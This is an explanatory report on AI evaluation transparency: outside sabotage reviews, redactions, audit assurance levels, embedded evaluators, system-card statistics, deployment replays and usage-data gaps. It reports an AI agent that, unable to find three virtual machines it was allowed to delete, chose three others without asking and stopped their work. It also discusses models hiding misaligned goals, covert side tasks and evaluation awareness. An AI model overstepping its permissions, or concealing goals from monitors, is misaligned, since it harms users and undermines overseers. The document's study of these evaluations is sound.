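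Private answers from a developer sometimes eased one of METR's worries while raising another. Opus 4.6 had scored well on a test of whether it could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiment was flawed and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

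### Redactions and vetoes

METR also gave its opinion on Anthropic's redactions. It considered how much was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were true, whether those reasons outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The 2026 report had five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR accepted all five, with some quibbles. It said that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

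This helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. In 2025, METR also got them more information. It recommended a summary of the redacted material on how the models differed in scale, and Anthropic's final report disclosed that the company had given METR an estimate and added some details.

Anthropic's veto in 2026 is harder to accept. Even an unused veto gives a reviewer a reason to soften its criticism, because a harsh review might never appear. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way. People would have noticed if none came out. METR reworded only one point, about changes in training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and says the missing detail was not essential to any major conclusion. METR wants future agreements to allow only redaction.

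Bowman and colleagues, who wrote Anthropic's 2025 report, largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers, but thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

### What evaluation reports leave out

METR's appendices explain what it saw, how long it had and what Anthropic could remove. Few evaluation reports have done this. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced models that developers or outsiders had published between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each report on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86.

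The reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on what the study calls integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators got the job, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Twelve of the 20 reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their backgrounds. Only seven disclosed anything about access, computing power or time. None indicated when its findings would go out of date.

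Only three reports scored above zero on integrity, and all three came from developers. The seven by outside groups (Apollo Research, METR and government institutes) all scored zero, though who chose and paid the evaluators matters most in those reports.

Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or did poor work. The scale is also coarse, and the newest report in the sample dates from February 2025. Few rules pushed evaluators to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study, 8 called for disclosure about integrity and 2 about access.

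### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that would tell readers how far to trust an audit. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal information, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
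| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

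The level describes how confident the auditor is in the finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The paper describes METR's 2025 sabotage review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. The two higher levels aren't feasible yet. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and their organisations could gain work if companies adopted its recommendations.

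At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. An auditor who examined only Mythos 5.2 in November would have missed Anthropic's stronger unreleased models, and the dispute over the company's research threshold depended partly on those models.

### Checking claims or publishing evidence

Auditors need claims to check, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She was writing for herself, not for METR. She points out that there is no settled way to measure this risk and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants outsiders to investigate the questions themselves, as scientists would, and to publish as much of their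 evidence as possible.

She expects this to help in several ways. Companies learn about safety methods mostly from what others publish, because they can't easily share them with competitors in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the discussion about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

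METR's 2026 review supports her complaint about vagueness. METR noted that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. An auditor who found some misbehaviour therefore could not have said that the claim was false.

Confidential audits let outside reviewers examine material that companies have good reason to withhold. Brundage and colleagues point out that much of this material also takes an expert to interpret. Financial auditors already work this way, examining private accounts and publishing an opinion that investors rely on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators start from developers' claims, verify or falsify them, and report publicly.

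The chain-of-thought episode in 2025 is good evidence that confidential work is useful, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have published its answers to the checklist. It also suggests that vague claims are a smaller obstacle than Cotra thinks, since METR wrote the precise claims itself and made Anthropic respond to them. But the public still doesn't know how much training pressure there was, and has to take METR's word that the pressure didn't change the conclusion.

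Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some of the evidence they publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study prevent readers from judging for themselves the point they would most like to check.

The better approach depends on the claim. A competent auditor's "yes" is nearly all a reader needs to confirm that a company finished its tests before it released a model. Whether a model would behave well when it thought nobody was watching is harder to judge. Experts disagree about what would count as an answer, so an auditor's "yes" is of little use without the evidence behind it. Most of the central claims in a sabotage report are of this second kind, and for those Cotra has the stronger case.

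### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The talks that followed were partly about who would control publication. Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but said it redacts confidential information.

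On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if its work is honest, so its reports should disclose the relationship and whether Anthropic had to approve them.

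OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, looking at whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
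- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, and that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

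Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Judging by the access Apollo describes, he is right, because an employee can ordinarily talk to colleagues the company hasn't selected. The pilot's length and depth resemble AAL-2, but its scope is too narrow to reveal much about the rest of OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

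Interviews also depend on whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviewing those colleagues, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

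### "External testing was consistent with our assessment"

A sentence like this in a system card sounds like an endorsement. It may be one, but each part of it leaves something open.

| Words | What to find out |
|---|---|
| "External" | Who did the work, who chose and paid them, and what other business they have with the developer |
| "testing" | Which version they tested, for how long and with what access, and whether they ever read the developer's argument |
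| "was consistent with" | Which result would have contradicted the developer, and whether this work could have produced it |
| "our assessment" | Whether they agreed with the reasoning or only with the conclusion |

The phrase "consistent with" is the weakest part of the reviewer's statement. If a tester spends a week with the public version of a model and sees no sign of hidden goals, that result is consistent with a model that has none and also with one that hides them well.

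If outside reviewers published their own report, it is better to read that than the developer's summary. In its 2026 review, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so Anthropic could truthfully have described the review as consistent with its own assessment. But METR also found significant problems in the reasoning behind 8 of 15 claims and was unsure whether the model could hide bad goals. METR had read the full report and questioned Anthropic for about three weeks, and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing any of this.

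## What do developers' reports reveal about real use?

Outside evaluators may get to question a developer's staff, but few see how customers use the finished product. The developer holds the records of customers' conversations with the product and decides what to publish about them, and most developers publish very little.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether a company has disclosed a particular fact about its main model or its own practices. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy.

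### What the Index asks

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic, from public material. An AI agent helped them find documents, and they reviewed everything it retrieved.

Thirty-six of the indicators concern what happens after a model's release. These are the most useful ones for a reader who wants to know about real use:

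| What the company should disclose | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Amount of use | Turn a failure rate into a number of failures |
| A representative, anonymised dataset that sorts requests into categories | Check the company's percentages, and see whether its safety tests resemble real requests |
| Split between consumers and businesses | Work out which safeguards apply to most of the use |
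| The company's main products and their monthly users | Find out which version of the system most people have |
| Its five largest government contracts | Identify uses where a failure could affect many people |
| Misuse incidents, and how often it enforces its usage policy | Compare the harm it predicted with the harm that occurred |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a score of 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, and gave xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise.

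The average fell 30% from its 2024 level of 58, partly because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind them, including Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Wan and colleagues published the same edition in a journal in 2026, and no newer one seems to have come out.

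### Usage evidence in system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives the model a score of 0.822 for harassment on the Production Benchmarks, which use difficult examples from real conversations. About 18% of the model's answers to the harassment examples therefore broke OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the result of nearly one in five doesn't show how often ChatGPT produces harassing content in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also includes an estimate for ordinary conversations with the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The test result is roughly 2,000 times that estimate. The two figures come from different models and the categories may not match exactly, but the choice of examples probably explains most of the gap.

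OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a factual error. It warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in normal use. The test can also miss errors, because users only flag mistakes they notice, so a wrong but plausible answer about a medicine may never be included.

Choosing cases this way can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each make mistakes in 10% of conversations, and the new one is no more likely to fail where the old one failed than anywhere else. On a test made up entirely of the old model's mistakes, the new model would get about 90% right and the old one would get most of it wrong, although they are equally reliable. The comparison is fairer if neither model made the original mistakes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says only that the cases came from users of its "prior models", so readers can't tell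 whether those included GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it compares Astra with.

Cards sometimes also report what the safeguards block. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Like the block rates for Fable 5.2, this figure doesn't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

### Replaying old conversations

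Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, criticise most safety tests because they cover too little, don't represent real use and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, propose replaying real conversations with the new model before its release. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol as follows:

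1. Take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, with identifying details removed.
2. Keep each conversation up to the last reply, and delete that reply.
3. Have GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply.
4. Have an AI model label the new replies for banned content or misaligned behaviour.
5. Do the same with GPT-5.5 and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming. The sample consists of real conversations, mostly ordinary requests. This partly addresses the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently.

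OpenAI predicted that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of banned sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and the rate of bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant changes in banned content. However, its statistical test was lenient, with up to a 10% chance in each category of finding a change when nothing had changed, and OpenAI didn't correct for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so one of the two predicted changes could easily be noise.

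Some evidence suggests that the method works. The Decoder reports that the method predicted the direction of error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with what the model had really done. The replay's rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. If the replay gives 10 cases per 100,000, a factor of 1.5 means the real number could be about 7 or 15. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since then.

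The replay changes only the last reply, so it can't show whether the new model would have taken the conversation in another direction earlier. People may also start using a more capable model for new tasks, which old conversations can't include. OpenAI samples only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out conversations with images or other media.

Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and call other software, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. A judge model then compared each replay with the original. It mistook the replay for the original 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

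These replays, which used work by OpenAI's own staff, predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model, which is good evidence for the method. In one case, a user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the model differently from its customers, so these rates are a poor guide to the risk for the public.

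### What people use the products for

Developers analyze real conversations in system cards to look for failures, and in usage studies to find out what people are trying to do. The two largest series of usage studies come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic publishes its Economic Index every few months. The January 2026 edition used conversations from November 2025. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used a sample from February 5 to 12. That sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced these one-week samples with a small sample taken continuously and linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users.

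In the June data, about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products were personal on weekdays, and just under 50% at weekends. The rest were for work or coursework. At weekends, people asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice, and less often for business letters and slides. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m.

Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal, so a test of whether Claude gives safe advice mostly measures how it treats people with personal problems.

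How much people delegate to Claude depends on the product as well as the task. A typical conversation about writing a blog post in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task, and the rest came from differences in the tasks. Safety results from conversations with a lot of human correction may not apply to Claude Code sessions.

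*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the main study of ChatGPT use. OpenAI researchers and academic economists wrote it, and the US National Bureau of Economic Research published it as a working paper in September 2025. It covers consumer accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the product. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70% in about a year. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and only a small share involved programming.

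Claude therefore appears to be used much more for work than ChatGPT, but the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic counts coursework separately, while the ChatGPT study divides all use into work and non-work. The ChatGPT study also excludes business accounts and is about a year older. Some of the gap is probably real, since programmers make up an unusually large share of Claude's users.

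### From a private conversation to a percentage

Companies can't publish the conversations themselves, so readers only see the end of a long process. Each step affects the result.

**Sampling.** The company first chooses which conversations to study. A one-week sample can mislead if something unusual happens that week. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic reduces this problem by sampling continuously.

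Next, the company removes names and other identifying details. This is difficult because a rare illness and the name of a small town may together be enough to identify someone. Removing more detail protects people better but can remove context that the next step needs.

**Labelling.** A model then reads each transcript and answers questions about it. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether a conversation was for work, education or personal purposes, how complex the task was and whether Claude had succeeded. This lets the company label a million conversations without employees reading them, but models make mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, below an earlier model's 0.943. OpenAI found that the grader had penalised GPT-5.5 for translating hateful text, although OpenAI's policy allows such translations.

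The company groups similar conversations into categories, and its choice of categories affects how uses rank. If it splits health questions into medical information, fitness and emotional support, each may look minor even though together they might be one of the largest groups.

A category with very few people in it could reveal who they are, so the company leaves it out or merges it with another. In its survey, Anthropic merged occupations with few respondents into similar ones. This loss of detail matters little for a study of the economy, but the most dangerous uses of a model are likely to be among the rarest, so it could remove the uses a safety researcher wants to see.

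Finally, the company calculates a percentage by dividing its count by the number of conversations, messages or users. If someone mentions suicide in one of their hundred messages, they count fully towards the share of users, but their other 99 messages lower the share of messages. The same behaviour can therefore produce a much higher percentage of users than of messages.

A conversation's occupation label may not match the user's job. Anthropic matches each task to the occupation that usually does it, so a "pharmacist" conversation may come from a patient. Managers made up 23% of respondents to its survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

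### Rare cases and false alarms

Labelling errors matter most when a company is looking for something rare. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations contain signs of a crisis. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable for many tasks. In 100,000 conversations, the result would be:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
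|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 499 | 634 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 99,351 | 99,366 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.63% of conversations, more than four times the true share. Only 135 of the 634 flags, or about 21%, are correct. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are so many harmless conversations that the false flags outnumber the real cases.

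If *p* is the true share, *s* the share of real cases that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A company that knows *s* and *f* can work backwards to the true share:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.15% again. But the estimate depends heavily on *f*. If *f* was really 0.5%, the company would estimate the true share at 0.26% if it believed *f* was 0.4%, and at 0.04% if it believed *f* was 0.6%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in *f* therefore changes the estimate by about three quarters.

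For 90% of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.015%. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 20,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms to show that the rate was that low. It takes less work to have people read a few hundred flagged conversations and count how many were flagged correctly. This requires reading private conversations about people's worst moments, but it gives a good estimate of the share of correct flags. It doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed.

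False alarms can also hide how large a change is. If the true share of crisis conversations doubled to 0.30%, the flagged share would rise only from 0.63% to 0.77%, an increase of about a fifth.

OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, but its published rates limit how high the false-alarm rate can be. A classifier that flags 0.03% of all replies can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.03% of the harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate in the example is far too high to apply to OpenAI's forecasts of banned content. Most of the flagged replies could still be false alarms, so readers need to know how many of the flags a person has confirmed.

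### From percentages to people

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many of them showed signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment in a given week.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
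| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These tiny percentages represent groups as large as a city's population. Adding the groups together could count some people more than once, because one person can be in several groups. Multiplying the weekly numbers by 52 doesn't give a reliable yearly total either, since the same people may appear week after week.

The estimates are also more sensitive to false alarms than a per-conversation figure would be. If an average user has 20 conversations a week and the classifier wrongly flags just 0.01% of harmless ones, it will wrongly flag about 0.2% of users at least once that week, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. OpenAI's real false-alarm rate must be lower than that, but readers can't tell how much lower. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method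 could change the numbers significantly.

The true figures could be higher or lower. Some people in distress never mention it to a chatbot, or mention it in a way the classifier misses. Signs of distress in a conversation also don't mean that ChatGPT caused it. To investigate whether it did, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

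OpenAI published the estimates with an update to ChatGPT's default model. In an addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement, but readers should also look for the failure rate, because a percentage reduction alone doesn't show how many bad responses remain. For example, at an invented failure rate of 20%, the old model would have responded poorly to 240,000 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning each week. After the update, the number would still be between 48,000 and 84,000.

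### Checking the figures from outside

Outsiders can compare a company's findings with public data, but no public source is a good match. WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to compare their automatic labels with human judgments, because nobody was supposed to read the private messages in their own study. Outside groups can also use it to run replay tests like OpenAI's. But people who know that strangers will read their conversations probably ask different questions, especially about their health or relationships.

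Surveys can cover people who don't use a product and the results of using it, neither of which a transcript can show. But they have their own selection problems. In Anthropic's survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. The survey is useful for comparing heavy users with each other, but not for estimating what the average worker thinks.

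One of its findings, for example, is that people who delegated whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than those who worked through tasks with it. Anthropic found that early adoption didn't explain the pattern. But people who already felt secure in their jobs may be more willing to delegate, so the finding doesn't prove that delegation improves anyone's prospects.

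A low share of use in Anthropic's data doesn't prove that a model can't do the work. The survey's respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggested. They may be overestimating AI, or they may do only some of the tasks in the official descriptions of their jobs.

### Does real use decide what companies test?

Real use clearly shapes OpenAI's tests for everyday harms, as the Production Benchmarks and the replays show. When the company updated ChatGPT in October 2025, it created new sets of tests for the system card. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra include long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which can reveal problems that a single reply wouldn't.

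The influence is harder to see in Anthropic's Economic Index, which is about work and the economy, but the index could still help a reader judge the company's system cards. If people often turn to Claude for medical information and emotional support at weekends, the card should include tests of long conversations on those subjects, run in the product where people have them. If Claude Code users often give one instruction and then leave the model to work, the tests of Claude Code should include long tasks without human correction.

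For the most serious dangers, companies are right not to choose tests by how common a use is. So few people ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon that a random sample of 100,000 conversations might not contain one genuine attempt. Developers have to imagine how an attacker would behave and test for that. Usage data can later show whether the attempts a company detected resembled the ones it had imagined. That would require companies to publish more about misuse, which is one of the things the Transparency Index asks for.

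## Who is missing from the usage data?

Developers exclude many conversations before they calculate percentages, so someone can use AI every day without appearing in any usage study. The data also can't show why some people don't use AI, because those people never appear in it.

### How people drop out of a study

Chatterji and colleagues give a detailed list of exclusions in their study of ChatGPT use. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from individual accounts and left out:

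- users who gave their age as under 18
- users who had told OpenAI not to train on their messages
- deleted conversations, and accounts that were closed or banned
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- business, enterprise and education plans

OpenAI now publishes similar data regularly under the name Signals. The latest edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers the free plan and three paid plans for individuals. OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use because it leaves out enterprise plans and Codex.

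According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), the Signals sample is a million messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. In 2025, the researchers removed only people who gave an age under 18. Signals therefore leaves out adults who never gave an age, who apparently would have counted in 2025.

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index covers the company's chat, Cowork and Claude Code products. It also covers the API, which other companies' software uses to access a model, but only traffic sent directly to Anthropic. Businesses that get Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon are missing.

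People who use a model through another company's product are especially hard to count. Suppose a nurse in Kenya uses an app that an American company built on Claude. If the company connects to Anthropic directly, the nurse's questions are in the API data but probably look like the activity of an American business. If the company connects through a cloud provider, the questions aren't in the data at all. Use of an app built on an OpenAI model would be missing from Signals either way, because Signals covers only ChatGPT.

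| Study | Users left out | Countries left out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study, 2025 | Under-18s, logged-out users, people who opted out of training, deleted chats, closed or banned accounts, business and education plans, API traffic | From the country comparison: those with a million people or fewer, and those that block ChatGPT |
| OpenAI Signals, October 2026 | Accounts without a declared age of 18 or over, enterprise plans, Codex, API traffic | Those with too little data, and those where OpenAI doesn't operate |
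| Economic Index, June 2026 | API customers who reach Claude through another company | Those outside the 121 in its ranking |

In February 2026, OpenAI listed seven countries where it didn't operate: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Some people there may still get access by making their connection appear to come from elsewhere. OpenAI estimates location from IP addresses and acknowledges that the estimates can be wrong, so it may count these people in another country.

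Small countries drop out of the usage data because samples contain too few of their messages. A country that sends one in 10,000 of the world's ChatGPT messages contributes about 100 messages to a sample of a million. If 30 of those are about work, the estimated share of work messages is 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Dividing the 100 messages among seven topics leaves only a handful for some of them.

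The data cover fewer countries as the questions get more detailed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person, estimates the use of images and other media for 126, and gives complete estimates by age for 111. The most detailed data, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), cover 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and only 74 of those countries have data for every quarter. Countries with few people or little use drop out first, and low use is more common in poor countries.

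### Use by national income

Anthropic compares countries with an index that adjusts for population:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

A value of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026) gives values from the June edition, which was still the latest in mid-November:

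| Country | Index |
|---|---|
| Australia | 6.40 |
| Uruguay | 1.89 |
| Peru | 1.05 |
| Brazil | 0.96 |
| Mexico | 0.63 |
| Haiti | 0.14 |

Claude use per working-age person is about 45 times as high in Australia as in Haiti. Editions of the country ranking are easy to confuse. In August, *AI Use in Ghana* (Adogla-Bessa, 2026) ranked Ghana 94th out of 116 countries, with an index of 0.27. Those figures probably come from an earlier edition, because the June ranking has 121 countries.

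When Anthropic introduced the index in 2025, it found that a 1% higher national income per person went with a 0.7% higher index. If that relationship holds at every level of income, the index is proportional to income to the power of 0.7. A country twice as rich as another would use about 1.6 times as much Claude per person, and a country ten times as rich about five times as much. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) puts income per person at about $2,700 in India and $90,000 in the United States. The formula predicts about 12 times as much use per person in the United States.

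This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that income causes the difference. Anthropic also mentions digital infrastructure and awareness of AI, and richer countries tend to have better infrastructure and greater awareness. The index covers only Claude, and people in a country with a low score may use a free or cheaper product from another company.

The gap between countries was not closing in early 2026. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of all per-capita use, up from 45%. If per-capita use were equal across about 120 countries, any 20 would account for 17%.

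### Fast growth and high use

OpenAI's reports give a more hopeful picture, mostly because they emphasise growth. Chatterji and colleagues compared May 2024 with May 2025 and found especially strong growth in countries with a national income of $10,000 to $40,000 per person. Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening* reports that adoption grew more than four times as fast in low- and middle-income countries as in wealthier ones. But India's income of $2,700 per person is well below the $10,000 to $40,000 range, at least at ordinary exchange rates, so strong growth within that range doesn't tell us much about the poorest countries.

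OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) includes countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. It groups countries by score, and the number of weekly users has grown fastest in the lower-scoring groups since July 2023. However, OpenAI measures each group against its own starting point, and a group that starts with very few users can grow quickly and still have few.

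An invented example shows how much this matters:

| | Poorer country | Richer country | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users per 100 people, first year | 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 9 |
| Users per 100 people, third year | 8 | 40 | 5 to 1 | 32 |
| Growth | 8 times | 4 times | | |

Usage grew twice as fast in the poorer country, so the ratio between the two countries fell by half, but the difference grew from 9 users per 100 people to 32. Someone could cite the ratio to argue that the gap was closing, or the difference to argue that it was widening.

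In August, OpenAI based its claim that "The adoption gap is closing" on changes in countries' ranks. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica had risen the most, but all three have an index above 1 for Claude, so by that measure they weren't low-use countries to begin with. Ranks also don't show the size of a change, since a country can pass several others with a tiny increase if they are close together. OpenAI's country table gives only ranks for messages per person, so readers can't calculate the gap.

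A country's usage rate also depends on which population is counted. Chatterji and colleagues divided the number of ChatGPT users in each country by the number of people with internet access. If 30% of a country's people are online and 20% of those use ChatGPT, this method gives a rate of 20%, but only 6% of the whole population uses it.

Microsoft has produced another measure, which covers more than one company's product. Wan and colleagues cite its estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, roughly 15% of the world's population. The estimate is a useful check on the overall scale, though Microsoft sells AI too. Microsoft's measure counts people, while the Anthropic index measures use, so the two can differ for a country where many people use AI occasionally.

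### A country's income is not a user's income

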